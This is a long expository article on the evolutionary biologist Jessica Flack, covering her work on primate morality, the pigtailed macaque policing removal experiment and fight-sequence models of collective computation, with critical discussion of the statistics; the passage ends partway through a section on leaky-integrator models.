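# Jessica Flack: from primate behavior to the Collective Computation Group at the Santa Fe Institute

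## Training in animal behavior and the move to the Santa Fe Institute

Jessica C. Flack is an evolutionary biologist who studies how groups of animals, cells or people jointly produce stable social structure, a process she calls collective computation. She earned a bachelor's degree from Cornell University in 1996 and a doctorate from Emory University in 2003. By then she was already affiliated with the Santa Fe Institute (SFI), a research institute in New Mexico, where she rose from graduate fellow to faculty member. She left in 2011 to build a research center at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and later returned to SFI as a professor.

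### Cornell and Emory

In the biography on her older SFI web page, Flack lists a BA with honors from Cornell and a doctorate in cognitive science, animal behavior and evolutionary theory. The list doesn't include physics or computer science, which she took up in Santa Fe and used throughout her later work.

Flack's doctoral supervisor was the Dutch primatologist Frans de Waal (1948–2024), according to *Jessica C. Flack* on Neurotree, an online genealogy of researchers. De Waal made his name by noticing that chimpanzees make up after fights. Emory University's *Emory primatologist Frans de Waal remembered* recounts that he saw opponents at the Arnhem Zoo kiss and embrace after a fight and called this reconciliation, a word that scientists had until then used only for humans. Colleagues outside primatology were often skeptical, so he collected data to persuade them. He moved to Emory in 1991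 and kept a small office on top of a tower overlooking an outdoor chimpanzee habitat. Sarah Brosnan, who finished a doctorate at Emory a year after Flack, remembered his advice on finding a research question: watch your animals and "they will tell you what's important". Flack says she has spent thousands of hours collecting behavioral data.

Her dissertation deals with conflict management, status signaling and social power among pigtailed macaques. Its title groups all three as "robustness mechanisms". Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its parts are disturbed or removed. Conflict management is whatever a group does to stop fights, limit them or repair the damage. Status signaling here means the subordination signal, a silent bared-teeth display by which one macaque acknowledges another's higher standing. Social power is the degree to which group members agree that an individual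 can win fights, and an observer can infer it from the subordination signals that the individual receives. Her best-known experiment, reported by Flack, Krakauer and de Waal (2005) in *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies*, tested robustness by removing the animals that break up fights in a macaque group and observing how the group changed.

### "Any Animal Whatever"

Flack was still a student when her first widely discussed publication came out. In *‘Any Animal Whatever’*, Flack and de Waal (2000) asked how far biology has shaped human morality. The title comes from Charles Darwin, who thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect came near the human level. They argued against Thomas Huxley, who in 1894 described morality as a human invention for restraining a nasty nature, and they found the same view in the biologists Richard Dawkins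 and George Williams. They asked where people got the strength and the wish to build morality if it is foreign to our nature, and why natural selection has not removed it if it is a disadvantageous accident of evolution.

Those questions are largely rhetorical and do little to settle the matter, since selection can leave a by-product in place for a long time. The essay relies mainly on comparative evidence. If morality evolved, some of its elements should appear in other social species, so Flack and de Waal look for them in monkeys and apes. Most of the data come from de Waal or other primatologists.

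They begin with reciprocity. De Waal had given a chimpanzee group bundles of leafy branches, tied so tightly that one animal could keep them all, and recorded nearly 7,000 interactions over food. Among nine adults, sharing was fairly balanced within pairs. Chimpanzee A was more likely to share with chimpanzee B if B had groomed A earlier that day, and less likely if A had groomed B. These records count against two simpler explanations. If grooming just put A in a good mood, A should have shared more with everyone, but A favored only the groomer. If owners gave up food to avoid attack, the aggression should have been aimed at owners, but most of it was aimed at beggars. Chimpanzees also retaliated. When A intervened in a fight against B, B was more likely to intervene against A later. The same study found no such pattern in rhesus or stumptail macaques, although other work found signs of revenge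 among male bonnet macaques.

The middle of the essay covers conflict resolution. A clear ranking settles many disputes before they become fights, because a monkey that bares its teeth to a superior leaves no doubt about who would win. When fights do break out, opponents can reconcile. To show that former opponents seek each other out, researchers compare the minutes after a fight with a matched period that didn't follow a fight. By this measure, stumptail macaques reconciled after 51.6 percent of conflicts, compared with 21.1 percent for rhesus macaques, which live under a stricter hierarchy.

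The essay also discusses the role of third parties, the topic closest to Flack's own research. In some species, a high-ranking animal stops fights without taking sides. Flack and de Waal see this as a possible sign of rudimentary justice, but they consider the objection that the animal may only want the noise to end. They reply that an animal with only that motive should forcefully support its best friend, and that intervening tends to make the screaming worse for a while. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on a guess about how a chimpanzee that dislikes noise would behave. The same pages include an early account of Flack's removal experiment with pigtailed macaques, which was unpublished at the time.

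The last body of evidence concerns empathy. In a group of seventeen chimpanzees, an analysis of 1,321 aggressive incidents showed that bystanders made more friendly contact just after a fight than at other times. They did so more after serious incidents than mild ones, and they approached victims more than aggressors. Researchers had looked for the same behavior in four macaque species and found no evidence of it. Monkeys may lack the cognitive abilities needed to console a victim, or doing so may be too dangerous in societies where aggression often spreads to bystanders.

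Flack and de Waal list four "ingredients of morality" and mark the items in which humans seem to have gone much further than most other animals.

| Ingredient | Found in other species | Much further developed in humans |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | Attachment, care for others in distress, catching another's emotion, special treatment of the disabled and injured | Trading places mentally with another |
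| Norms | Prescriptive social rules | Internalizing rules and anticipating punishment; expectations about how one ought to be treated |
| Reciprocity | Giving, trading and revenge; aggression against those who break the rules of exchange | |
| Getting along | Peacemaking, avoiding conflict, negotiating between interests | Concern for the community and for good relationships |

In the essay, Flack and de Waal hesitate to call any species but our own "moral beings," because other primates cannot abstract a rule from its context or debate it. They refuse to derive ethical norms from nature. They also argue that an animal can show community concern without thinking about the community as such, as long as it works toward surroundings that suit its own interests. Even when group members settle on a tacit social contract, it reflects a compromise among unequal parties and may be unjust.

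Several commentators nonetheless thought the two had claimed more. Their response, *Being Nice Is Not a Building Block of Morality* (Flack and de Waal 2000), identifies the building blocks as the capacities that make a behavior possible, rather than the behavior itself. For food sharing, these include tolerance and sensitivity to others' needs. Such capacities are morally neutral, since the ability to see things from another's side helps with deceiving as well as with sharing food. Flack and de Waal characterize morality as a sense of right and wrong "born out of group-wide systems of conflict management based on shared values", which leaves room for punishment as well as kindness. The response tightens the original claim as much as it clarifies it. The critics had some reason for their reading, because the original essay's abstract had called food sharing, reconciliation and mediation "the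 very building blocks of moral systems".

Flack and de Waal did not resolve their disagreement with Jerome Kagan, Hans Kummer and Irwin Bernstein, who objected that the essay attributed human-like minds to animals when simpler explanations might do. Flack and de Waal replied that when closely related species act alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that the causes are similar, unless evidence forces another conclusion. They conceded that the dispute was more about assumptions than facts. They also agreed with the primatologist Bernard Thierry that anyone who starts from human morality and looks for its parts in animals will tend to find them, and that nobody can avoid this bias entirely.

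In the response, the two suggest in passing that natural selection may have made the building blocks, while some other process, "perhaps self-organization", assembled them into a moral system. The remark looks more interesting given that Flack went on to study how interactions among individuals add up to something at the level of the group.

### Rules of play among young chimpanzees

The essay had cited a 1996 master's thesis by Lisa Jeannotte, an Emory student, as a hint that young chimpanzees adjust their behavior because they expect punishment. Flack, Jeannotte and de Waal tested this idea more fully in *Play Signaling and the Perception of Social Rules by Juvenile Chimpanzees* (2004). They examined whether chimpanzees recognize prescriptive social rules, which they defined as statistical regularities in behavior that somebody enforces. Jeannotte was the main observer. The observations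 covered eight juveniles at the field station of Yerkes, Emory's primate center, and totaled 205 hours between March and November 1993. A second set added 100 hours to catch more of the rare occasions when adults interfered in play.

Chimpanzee play involves wrestling, slapping and dragging, and can look like a fight. Chimpanzees show they are playing by making an open-mouthed "play face" or a panting laugh. Older partners gave one of these signals in 78 percent of bouts when the younger partner's mother was more than ten meters away, 86 percent when she was nearer and in view, and 88 percent when she was within two meters. The older partner's own mother made no significant difference. The team concluded that juveniles signal to keep a protective mother from stopping the play.

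The team also wrongly predicted that older juveniles would play more gently near their younger playmate's mother. Instead, the share of bouts at the roughest level rose from 15 percent when she was far away to 22 percent when she was close by. This result counted against learning by punishment, which should have reduced the rough play. Adults also intervened in only 65 of 1,424 play bouts, which gave juveniles few chances to learn by simple association. Flack and colleagues therefore favored the explanation that juveniles had some causal understanding of what mothers do.

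The last step, the inference about what the juveniles understand, is the weakest. Juveniles signal more as play gets rougher, whoever is watching, and play was rougher near the mothers. The analysis tests signaling against distance and roughness separately, so rougher play could account for part of the increase near mothers. The sample is also one group with eight young animals. The finding that juveniles signal more near one particular onlooker is more secure.

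### The Santa Fe Institute

The Santa Fe Institute, which Flack joined, describes itself in a job advertisement, *Postdoctoral Research Fellowship*, as "a private, not-for-profit research and education facility". It specializes in complex systems, which have many interacting parts and whose overall behavior is hard to predict from the parts alone. A small resident faculty works alongside external members who keep their posts elsewhere; *SFI welcomes new External Faculty 2024* (2024) mentions ties to more than 70 institutions. Mathematicians, physicists, biologists and social scientists share the building. In a later announcement from the institute, Flack praised it as a rare place for turning philosophy into "rigorous, quantitative science in real time".

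Flack first came across the Santa Fe Institute's work as a Cornell freshman, in the stacks of Mann Library, according to the institute's page for her research group. In the summer of 2000, as a graduate student, she attended its Complex Systems Summer School in Budapest, directed by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. The program was probably similar to the next year's, which lasted four weeks, according to the institute's *2001 Complex Systems Summer School Budapest*. The 2001 school opened with lectures and laboratories on nonlinear dynamics, statistical mechanics, information theory, the theory of computation and computer modeling, most of which would have been new to someone trained to watch primates.

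Soon after the school, Flack received a graduate fellowship at SFI. The group's page treats a lunch she had there with Murray Gell-Mann as a turning point. Gell-Mann, a founder of the institute and a Nobel laureate in physics known for his work on the quark, spent two and a half hours telling her about the history and significance of coarse-graining and renormalization group theory. Coarse-graining means replacing many fast-changing details with a few slower summary quantities, such as an average. For example, a physicist with a grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, can replace every block of nine with its majority direction, work out the rule that governs the blocks, and then group the blocks in the same way. Physicists use renormalization group theory to track how the rules change with each step, and so which details still matter at large scales.

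This is Flack's own account, and the page gives no date for the lunch except that she was a graduate student, which puts it between 2000 and 2003. It is easy to see why the idea appealed to her, since a log of which macaque bared its teeth to which records many small events, and social power is a slower-changing quantity that summarizes them. In her later work she argued that the animals do some of this summarizing themselves.

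The order of Flack's posts at SFI is clear, but the dates are uncertain. Her graduate fellowship became a postdoctoral fellowship under Ellen Goldberg, then SFI's president, funded by a National Science Foundation grant for bridging theory and experiment. She then held a two-year postdoc paid for by the institute's core funds, followed by a faculty post that began in about 2008, according to the group's page. When Flack later returned from Wisconsin, SFI announced that she had spent three years as a postdoc and five on the resident faculty before leaving in 2011. That would mean she started as a postdoc in about 2003 and joined the faculty in about 2006. Another chronology lists her as a postdoc from 2004 to 2007.

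These accounts may refer to different appointments. The chimpanzee study of 2004 and the macaque study of 2005 both list SFI among her affiliations, but neither states her rank. Only an appointment record could settle the year. By 2011, the entry *Jessica Flack* on the Santa Fe Institute's wiki for that year's summer school listed her as a professor and as co-director, with the evolutionary theorist David Krakauer, of a Collective Social Computation Group.

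## The macaque experiment: removing the animals that stop fights

Flack's best-known experiment used a captive breeding group of 84 pigtailed macaques at the Yerkes primate center, near Lawrenceville, Georgia. The group lived in a 125-by-65-foot outdoor compound with indoor housing attached. Flack observed them from June to October 1998. De Waal had trained her, and she practiced for 150 hours before collecting data.

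The group included four adult males, 25 adult females and 19 subadults, and the rest were juveniles and infants. In their native Southeast Asia, female pigtailed macaques stay with their female relatives and males leave at puberty. Yerkes imitated this by taking young males out and bringing in new adult males about every four years. The three males that Flack later removed had arrived in June 1996.

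### Why powerful animals can police cheaply

Policing is impartial intervention by a third party in a fight between two others. It puzzles evolutionary biologists because the animal that intervenes risks being bitten, while the whole group benefits from less fighting. Flack, de Waal and Krakauer measured this risk in *Social Structure, Robustness, and Policing Cost in a Cognitively Sophisticated Species* (2005) by recording what happened to the animals that intervened. A policing monkey might threaten both opponents, stand between them, or just approach within a few meters. Flack recorded 447 such acts by adults and subadults over 156 hours, compared with 1,135 interventions in which the third party took a side.

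Policing worked in 189 cases, or 42 percent. To count as effective, an intervention had to stop the fight or lower its intensity within five seconds, while the opponents were visibly paying attention to the intervening animal. Half of all fights lasted 15 seconds or less, so some would have ended anyway. Flack and colleagues conceded that they could not match these fights with similar ones in which nobody intervened.

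Monkeys that policed fights, intervening without taking sides, faced aggression in 8 percent of their attempts, compared with 14 percent for monkeys that took sides. But when each animal's rate was counted equally, the average was 0.15 per intervention for both policing and taking sides. Impartiality alone therefore did not protect an ordinary monkey. The overall rate for policing was lower because the animals that policed most often rarely faced retaliation.

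The alpha, beta and delta males and the alpha female averaged 34.5 effective policing acts each, or 138 of the 189 in total. Flack and colleagues report an average of 5.8 for the other 44 adults and subadults, but this cannot be right if the total is correct, because only 51 acts remain, slightly more than one per animal.

Their explanation for why some monkeys can stop fights is social power. In any pair of pigtailed macaques, the same animal almost always gives the subordination signal, a silent baring of the teeth. Flack recorded 1,218 of these displays in peaceful moments and scored each monkey's power by how many it received and how many different monkeys gave them. Fights among macaques often involve several animals, so a monkey that intervenes may be attacked if only one of them fears it. A monkey that nearly all the others have already deferred to can end a fight by approaching.

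Power was very unevenly distributed. The average score was 81 and the alpha male's was 1,101. Among the twelve animals above the average, those with more power policed more successfully and received less aggression in return. Below the average, power predicted little. The number of relatives a monkey had in the group did little to explain which monkeys policed. Among the top twelve, power accounted for over 90 percent of the variation in both policing success and aggression received, but the alpha male's data point is far from the others and pulls the fitted line toward it. The precise fit therefore deserves less weight, though the general pattern is believable.

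Flack and colleagues also built a mathematical model to explore which societies could benefit from policing. In the model, two randomly chosen animals with powers x₁ and x₂ fight with probability e^(−r|x₁ − x₂|), where r is a constant. Fights therefore become less likely as the gap in power widens, but they also become more harmful. A policer of power Y, at the 99th percentile of the group, succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−r|Y − m|), where m is the power of the stronger opponent. As power becomes more unequal, the expected harm from conflict first rises and then falls. It falls fastest when power follows a lognormal distribution, in which most animals have similar power and a few have much more, as at Yerkes.

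On this account, effective policing is rare because a society would have to pass through a disadvantageous middle range of inequality in power to reach it. Flack and colleagues said explicitly that the model does not explain how policing began. But it gave them a reason to expect little effective policing in rhesus macaques, among which power seemed more evenly distributed.

### Ten days without three males

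Flack and colleagues took the idea of a knockout experiment from genetics, where researchers disable a gene and infer its function from what goes wrong. On one randomly chosen day every two weeks, they confined the alpha, beta and delta males indoors for ten hours. The males could still hear the group and to some extent see it, but had very little physical contact with it. Flack waited two hours for the disturbance to subside, then observed the group for eight hours. This produced 78 hours of data from about ten days of removals, compared with 156 hours from days when no males were removed. Spreading the removals over 20 weeks kept them from coinciding with changes in weather or human activity.

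The alpha female also policed but stayed in the group, so the experiment reduced policing without eliminating it. Flack told Scientific American (*Monkey Police Provide Social Stability*) that removing her would have disrupted the whole social structure, and that longer removals of the males might have started struggles over rank.

Flack and colleagues set out four possible outcomes and compared 32 measures of behavior among the 45 remaining adults and subadults. If policers affect only the fights they enter, nothing else should change. If the group has spare capacity, other animals should take over and impartial interventions should increase. If the group destabilizes, aggression should rise and friendly behavior fall, while the monkeys keep intervening in the same ways. If the group shifts toward rhesus society, aggression should also rise and friendly behavior fall, but the monkeys should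 start intervening in new ways, such as attacking the victim or siding with relatives.

The main results are below. The intensity scale has seven points, from a threat to a long bite. Flack and colleagues ran many tests, so they required p-values well below the usual 0.05. The last column shows which differences met this requirement.

| Average per animal | Control days | Removal days | p-value | Significant after correction |
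|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of one-on-one aggression | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.02 | No |
| Rate of aggressive intervention in others' fights | 0.08 | 0.13 | <0.001 | Yes |
| Intensity of that intervention | 3.13 | 3.57 | 0.001 | Yes |
| Intensity of aggression redirected at bystanders | 2.47 | 3.08 | 0.005 | Yes |
| Rate of joining another animal's attack | 0.02 | 0.04 | <0.001 | Yes |
| Share of fights followed by friendly contact | 0.25 | 0.17 | <0.001 | Yes |
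| Grooming received | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.005 | Yes |
| Sitting in contact | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.37 | No |
| Share of aggression that was two-way | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.79 | No |
| Share of interventions that calmed or ended a fight | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 | No |

Biting also rose (p = 0.01) and play fell (p = 0.014). The play result is harder to check because the counts printed with it add up to 65 animals instead of 45. Monkeys spent slightly more time near one another (0.29 against 0.27). Flack and colleagues describe this as an increase in passive affiliation, but the joint test for proximity and contact-sitting did not meet the significance threshold they had set.

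The results best fit destabilization, since aggression rose, reconciliation fell, and no measure of how the monkeys responded to aggression or intervened changed significantly. It is less certain that no other monkey took over the policing, because twenty animals made a larger share of their interventions impartial on removal days, while eight made a smaller share (p = 0.06). Some of the remaining monkeys may have tried to police and failed, as the earlier work on power would predict.

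Flack and colleagues also concluded that policers prevent fights from starting, but the raw totals give little support for this. Flack recorded 1,111 fights on control days (7.1 an hour) and 570 on removal days (7.3 an hour). The control total may include fights that involved the three males, which would hide some increase among the other animals. Pairs of opponents, counted separately within each fight, rose from 15.4 to 17.0 an hour. On removal days, the number of animals in each fight seems to have increased more than the number of fights per hour, and the doubling of joint attacks also suggests this.

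### Three versions of the same network

Half a year later, the same observations appeared in *Nature* with a new co-author, Michelle Girvan, a physicist then at SFI. In *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006) built four networks of the monkeys, linking pairs that groomed, played, sat in contact or sat within arm's reach, with one network for each behavior. A monkey's "social niche" is its set of connections across all four. Flack did the observing, but the paper does not list who did what, so Girvan's exact share is unknown.

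Removing three well-connected males from a network changes it even if no other monkey alters its behavior, because every monkey that groomed with them loses a partner. To separate this effect from a real change in behavior, the team compared three networks: the control days as observed, the same control data with the three males deleted, and the days when the males were actually absent. Any difference between the second and third networks must come from the animals that remained. Because longer observation turns up more partners, the team also randomly sampled the control records so that each condition had 235 snapshots of the group.

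Monkeys had significantly fewer grooming partners (p = 0.009) and play partners (p = 0.027) when the males were actually absent from the group than when they were only left out of the data. The number of contact-sitting partners did not change significantly, and the number of neighbors within arm's reach rose slightly, just short of significance. The paper's abstract describes smaller networks of all four kinds, but these tests support that only for grooming and play.

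The second property was reach, the number of animals within two steps of a given monkey. Reach matters because behavior can spread from one animal to the next. A monkey that has just been groomed may groom another, and one that joins a fight may bring in its own supporters. The team compared each network with 500 random networks that kept each animal's number of partners. Reach was always lower than in the random networks, and it was lower still when the males were actually absent than when they were only deleted from the network. Flack and colleagues suggest that monkeys cut back their wider connections to keep aggression from spreading when no one is there to contain it. The same pattern would appear if monkeys simply kept to familiar partners when the group was tense.

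Assortativity is the tendency of animals to associate with others that have a similar number of partners. It was higher in grooming, play and contact-sitting during the real absence than in the deleted version, meaning that monkeys mixed less with others whose social position differed from their own. The main paper reports no significance test for the differences in reach and assortativity between the two conditions.

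Clustering measures how often two partners of the same monkey are also partners of each other, so high values suggest cliques. It rose significantly only in the network of animals sitting near one another (p = 0.03). Even this may partly reflect the slightly larger number of neighbors, because networks with more links tend to have higher clustering. The loss of grooming and play partners is better supported, but press coverage still emphasized the cliques. The Economist's *The police are a bunch of monkeys* (2006) described a troop splitting into cliques as its social network broke down.

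### Were the males missed for their policing?

The experiment studied one group over about ten removal days. The tests treat the 45 monkeys as independent observations, but they all lived through the same days, and one bad fight could raise several animals' scores at once. The p-values therefore make the evidence about macaque groups in general look stronger than it is.

Flack and colleagues found good evidence against the obvious alternative explanation, that removing the top males set off a contest for rank, at least within ten hours. In such a contest, challengers would have fought back more when attacked and started more fights with their superiors. Monkeys did not fight back more, and low-ranking ones started significantly fewer fights with their superiors when the males were away (p < 0.001).

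The males might instead have mattered socially for reasons other than policing. They were among the better-connected animals in three of the four networks, but they did not receive unusual amounts of grooming or link otherwise separate parts of the group. Across the group, the number of subordination signals a monkey received had no detectable relationship with how often it lay on the shortest path between two others.

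Flack and colleagues also wanted to know whether losing any animal would have had the same effect. They had not planned a test of this, but near the end of the study veterinarians permanently removed a sick, very low-ranking female that had never policed effectively. After she was gone, none of the measures that had worsened without the males got worse, and aggressive interventions became slightly milder. This is a weak control because it compares one low-ranking female with three large, powerful males. Confining three other animals for ten hours would have been a fairer comparison and would have shown how much of the effect came from the disturbance of catching and confining monkeys.

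Studies of captive pigtailed macaques in the 1970s found that aggression increased when researchers removed alpha males but not when they removed mid-ranking animals. Flack and colleagues cite these results as supporting evidence, but note that the studies lacked adequate controls and did not establish what the removed animals did for the group.

This evidence does not separate the effects of policing from those of power, because the same few animals at Yerkes were both powerful and policed fights. Effective interventions occurred in fewer than a fifth of fights, so the males can hardly have changed the whole group through those fights alone. Flack and colleagues suggest that the males' mere presence changed what the others were willing to do. That seems likely, but monkeys might also behave better around any large male that could hurt them, whether or not he broke up fights. A decisive test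 would need powerful males that do not police.

### Rhesus macaques and other species

Flack and de Waal's prediction that rhesus macaques would keep order by reinforcing the hierarchy, rather than through impartial interventions, has not held up well. *Policing in Nonhuman Primates* (Beisner and McCowan, 2013) draws on 1,500 hours of observation of seven captive rhesus groups in California. Only 8 percent of interventions were impartial, compared with 28 percent among the Yerkes pigtails, but these met with aggression in just 3 of 440 cases. Groups with more successful impartial interventions in fights among three or more animals had less wounding. Wounding was higher where monkeys more often reinforced the hierarchy by backing their dominant relatives.

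With only seven groups, these comparisons are fragile. Under the fitted model, the group with the most such interventions would have about 1/45 as much wounding as the group with the fewest, a difference too large to take at face value. Beisner and McCowan also question the definition of policing. They argue that siding with an unrelated, lower-ranking animal can serve the same purpose, because groups where this happened more often had less severe aggression or fewer animals that staff had to remove for social reasons.

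*Social power, conflict policing, and the role of subordination signals* (2016) also challenged the assumption that power among rhesus macaques is too evenly distributed for policing. It examined subordination signals in seven captive groups and found that a few rhesus macaques had far more power than the rest, and that power predicted who policed. Its scores are not directly comparable with Flack's because its measure included indirect chains of signals and hers did not. On this evidence, the link between power and policing extends beyond pigtailed macaques, and Flack and colleagues drew too sharp a distinction between the two species.

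In the closest follow-up to the Yerkes removals, *High rates of aggression do not predict rates of trauma* (2019), Beisner, Wooddell, Hannibal and colleagues studied six captive rhesus groups through several disturbances, including temporary removals of the animals that policed. In undisturbed periods, more impartial intervention was associated with fewer injuries, as Flack's account would suggest. But after the policers were removed, higher rates of aggression were associated with fewer injuries. A rise in aggression is therefore a poor measure of harm, which complicates the meaning of "destabilized" because most of the Yerkes measures of conflict concern aggression. The increase in biting at Yerkes is better evidence of harm.

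Baboons provide the main contrary evidence. *Knockouts of high-ranking males have limited impact on baboon social networks* examined 29 natural losses of alpha or beta males in a wild population. The only significant effect among adult females was a small drop in the number of grooming partners in the first month, which had disappeared by the second. *The effects of alpha male removal on the social behavior* (Orient and Guillén-Salazar, 2021) found that females in a captive group of olive baboons became more friendly and tolerant after the alpha male left. These studies count against a general rule that groups fall apart without their top males. They are weaker evidence about policing, because it seems to be rare in baboons and monthly averages could easily miss changes that last a few hours.

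Van der Marel, Francis and colleagues (2026), in *Social manipulations trigger shifts in group-level dominance patterns*, made the comparison by rank that the Yerkes experiment lacked. They removed and later returned both top-ranked and lower-ranked monk parakeets in captive groups. The total amount of aggression stayed about the same, but its direction changed, and the return of top-ranked birds had especially strong effects. None of the removed birds regained its old rank. This supports Flack's decision to keep the macaque removals short, though short removals could not show whether a pigtailed group left without its policers for weeks would recover, settle into a different way of managing conflict, or split up.

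## From fight records to a theory of collective computation

The removal experiment compared days with and without three males. Flack's 1998 records also listed nearly every fight in order, with the names of the monkeys involved. Over the next two decades, she and several collaborators used that sequence to work out how individual decisions produce large fights and, eventually, a stable power structure.

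### Inferring decision rules from fights

Game theorists usually assume the payoffs of fighting or yielding and then work out which strategy would win, but nobody knows the payoffs for a monkey in a brawl. In *Inductive Game Theory and the Dynamics of Animal Conflict*, DeDeo, Krakauer and Flack (2010) used inductive game theory, which infers individuals' decision rules from records of what they did, without assuming payoffs. Simon DeDeo, then at SFI and the University of Tokyo, wrote the simulation and analyzed its output. Flack supplied and analyzed the observations, and all three designed the simulations.

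The record covered 1,096 fights over 158 hours among 48 adults and subadults. The median fight involved three animals and the largest 36. The team ignored who attacked whom and kept only a list of the animals in each fight.

Fight sizes alone showed no pattern over time, since a large fight did not make another large one more likely. The names were more informative. For every pair of monkeys, the team counted how often B was in the fight right after one that involved A. B might just fight a lot, so the team also shuffled the order of the fights many times, keeping each fight's participants together. The average count in the shuffled records served as a null model, an estimate of what would happen if order did not matter. The measure of interest is the difference between the two counts, divided by the number of A's fights:

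ΔP(A→B) = [N(B after A) − N_null(B after A)] / N(A)

In an invented example, A takes part in 20 fights, and B appears in the next fight after 8 of them. In the shuffled records, B follows A 5 times on average, so ΔP is (8 − 5)/20 = 0.15. The simulation treats this as a 15 percent chance that A's presence in one fight prompts B to join the next. It would treat a negative value as the chance that A's presence prompts B to stay out.

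Of 2,304 possible links, 296 were detectably positive, compared with an average of 212 in the shuffled records (p < 0.001). The order of fights therefore carried some information. But about seven in ten of the 296 links could have turned up by chance, so the network is a poor guide to which monkey provokes which.

The team then tested three kinds of rule: one monkey reacts to an individual in the previous fight, one monkey reacts to a particular pair, or two monkeys react jointly to one individual. Each rule had a cautious version (AND), which required a prompt from every relevant individual or pair, and a quick-tempered version (OR), which required only one.

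To continue the invented example, suppose the last fight involved A, C and D, and only two of the pairs matter to B. A and C prompt B 50 percent of the time, and A and D prompt B 40 percent of the time. A cautious B joins with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. A quick-tempered B joins with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70.

Each simulated sequence started with a fight between two monkeys. The program then applied the rule to the whole group to decide who fought next, and repeated this until the rule produced no more fights.

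| Who reacts to whom | Version | Average largest fight in a sequence | Average fights in a sequence | Match with the real group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monkey to one individual | AND | 2.02 | 1.10 | Too few large fights |
| One monkey to one individual | OR | 2.03 | 1.15 | Too few large fights |
| One monkey to a pair | AND | 2.89 | 2.12 | Close |
| One monkey to a pair | OR | 5.59 | 3.73 | Too many large fights |
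| Two monkeys to one individual | AND | 19.9 | 108 | Far too many large fights |
| Two monkeys to one individual | OR | About 40 | Well over 100 | Far too many large fights |

Only the cautious pair rule came close to the real distribution of fight sizes, although it slightly underestimated the number of fights among ten or more animals. DeDeo and colleagues concluded that monkeys decide whether to fight by remembering who fought alongside or against whom. When the team randomly reassigned the rule's probabilities among the monkeys, the simulation could barely predict which animals fought often. Rounding the probabilities to five levels, from "strongly avoid" to "strongly join", worsened the predictions much less. The identities of the monkeys therefore seem to matter more than the exact probabilities.

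The pair rule has 54,144 adjustable probabilities, far more than the number of fights. The team estimated that only about 2,000 of them had much influence, and found that the rule still beat the simpler one after a penalty for complexity. That calculation treats thousands of overlapping tallies from the same fights as independent, so it overstates the evidence for the pair rule. The rule also fits worst for the most and least powerful monkeys, and the most powerful include the policers from Flack's earlier work.

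The paper also claims that memory, rather than immediate competition for resources, drives the fights, but its test does not establish this because none of the six models included food or mates. Caretakers fed the monkeys during observations, and fight sizes varied around feeding times. Monkeys that gathered at the food could have appeared in successive fights without remembering anything about the previous one.

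### How few rules are enough?

*Capturing collective conflict dynamics with sparse social circuits* (2014) exposed a further weakness in the 2010 result. Edward Lee and Bryan Daniels, working with Flack and Krakauer at the Center for Complexity and Collective Computation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, found that many different settings of the pair rule's probabilities produce the same distribution of fight sizes. A good match with that distribution is therefore weak evidence that the inferred probabilities are right.

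To address this, they looked for a smaller "social circuit", a wiring diagram in which each link gives the chance that one animal or group draws another into the next fight. They used sparse coding, a technique from neuroscience that describes each observation as a combination of a few recurring parts. Daniels, Krakauer and Flack had tried it on the fight records in 2012. It picked out about a dozen groups of one to five monkeys that regularly turned up in fights. The team then measured ΔP between these groups, and from the groups to individual monkeys.

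With twelve groups and 47 monkeys, this leaves about 700 possible links (12 × 12 + 12 × 47), compared with about 50,000 for the full pair rule. Lee and colleagues call the fit "comparatively reasonable" and do not establish the smallest number of links that would work. Hundreds of links apparently work about as well as tens of thousands. This also makes the model a more believable account of what monkeys know, because no macaque could track 50,000 probabilities, but it might remember that a few particular animals often fight together.

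In *Control of finite critical behaviour in a small-scale social system*, Daniels, Krakauer and Flack returned to the 1998 data to find out how far the group was from a tipping point beyond which small fights would routinely become very large ones. In a 2017 Quanta Magazine interview, *How Nature Solves Problems Through Computation*, Flack said that about three to five monkeys would have to become more willing to join fights to push the group past that point. Some monkeys had much more influence than others. These results come from simulations, and the removal experiment did not test them.

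### From fights to social power

Flack's main example of collective computation is social power, the group's agreement about who can win fights. *Multiple time-scales and the developmental dynamics of social systems* (Flack, 2012) describes how it builds up. Two monkeys fight repeatedly, and the results vary with fatigue, recent wins and which allies are nearby. Over time, body size, experience and a larger alliance network favor one of them. Once the other has lost often enough, it gives the subordination signal in a peaceful moment.

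Flack interprets this signal as a contract in which the weaker monkey agrees to yield in later disputes. The two can then groom or sit together with less risk of a fight. They still fight occasionally, which lets the weaker monkey overturn the arrangement if it grows stronger.

The signals were much steadier than the fights. Among 761 pairs that fought, the outcome changed 292 times from one fight to the next. Among 704 pairs that exchanged signals, the direction reversed only twice in four months. Flack calculated that signal direction changes about 165 times more slowly than fight outcomes, though her totals imply a figure nearer 135. Both figures are imprecise because they depend on just two reversals. The average pair also exchanged fewer than two recorded signals, and a pair with only one couldn't show a reversal. Signal direction probably does change more slowly than fight outcomes,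 but these data are too sparse to establish how much more slowly.

To measure power, Flack multiplied the number of signals a monkey received by the number of different monkeys that gave them. A monkey with 20 signals from ten others scores 200, and one with 20 signals from two others scores 40. For the same number of signals, a monkey scores higher when more of the others agree in deferring to it. *A Family of Algorithms for Computing Consensus about Node State*, from Eleanor Brush's work with Krakauer and Flack, treated measuring such agreement as a more general problem about networks.

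A monkey's power should change more slowly than any one of its relationships, because many signals have to change before the total changes much. Flack acknowledged that she did not have enough data to measure how fast power changes.

### Why stubborn monkeys may help the group

Krakauer and Flack had found that the most powerful monkeys were usually the best fighters, and that the group benefited from having only three or four powerful monkeys. It was unclear how the monkeys arrived at this arrangement when none knew everyone's strength. Brush, then at the University of Maryland, studied this question with Krakauer and Flack in *Conflicts of interest improve collective computation of adaptive social structures* (2018).

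They adapted a "leaky integrator" model from neuroscience, as IBTimes UK reported. In its simplest form, such a model keeps a running total of evidence, x, and updates it after each fight to (1 − λ)x + e, where e is the latest result and λ is the share of older evidence that fades. The animal acts when the total crosses a threshold.

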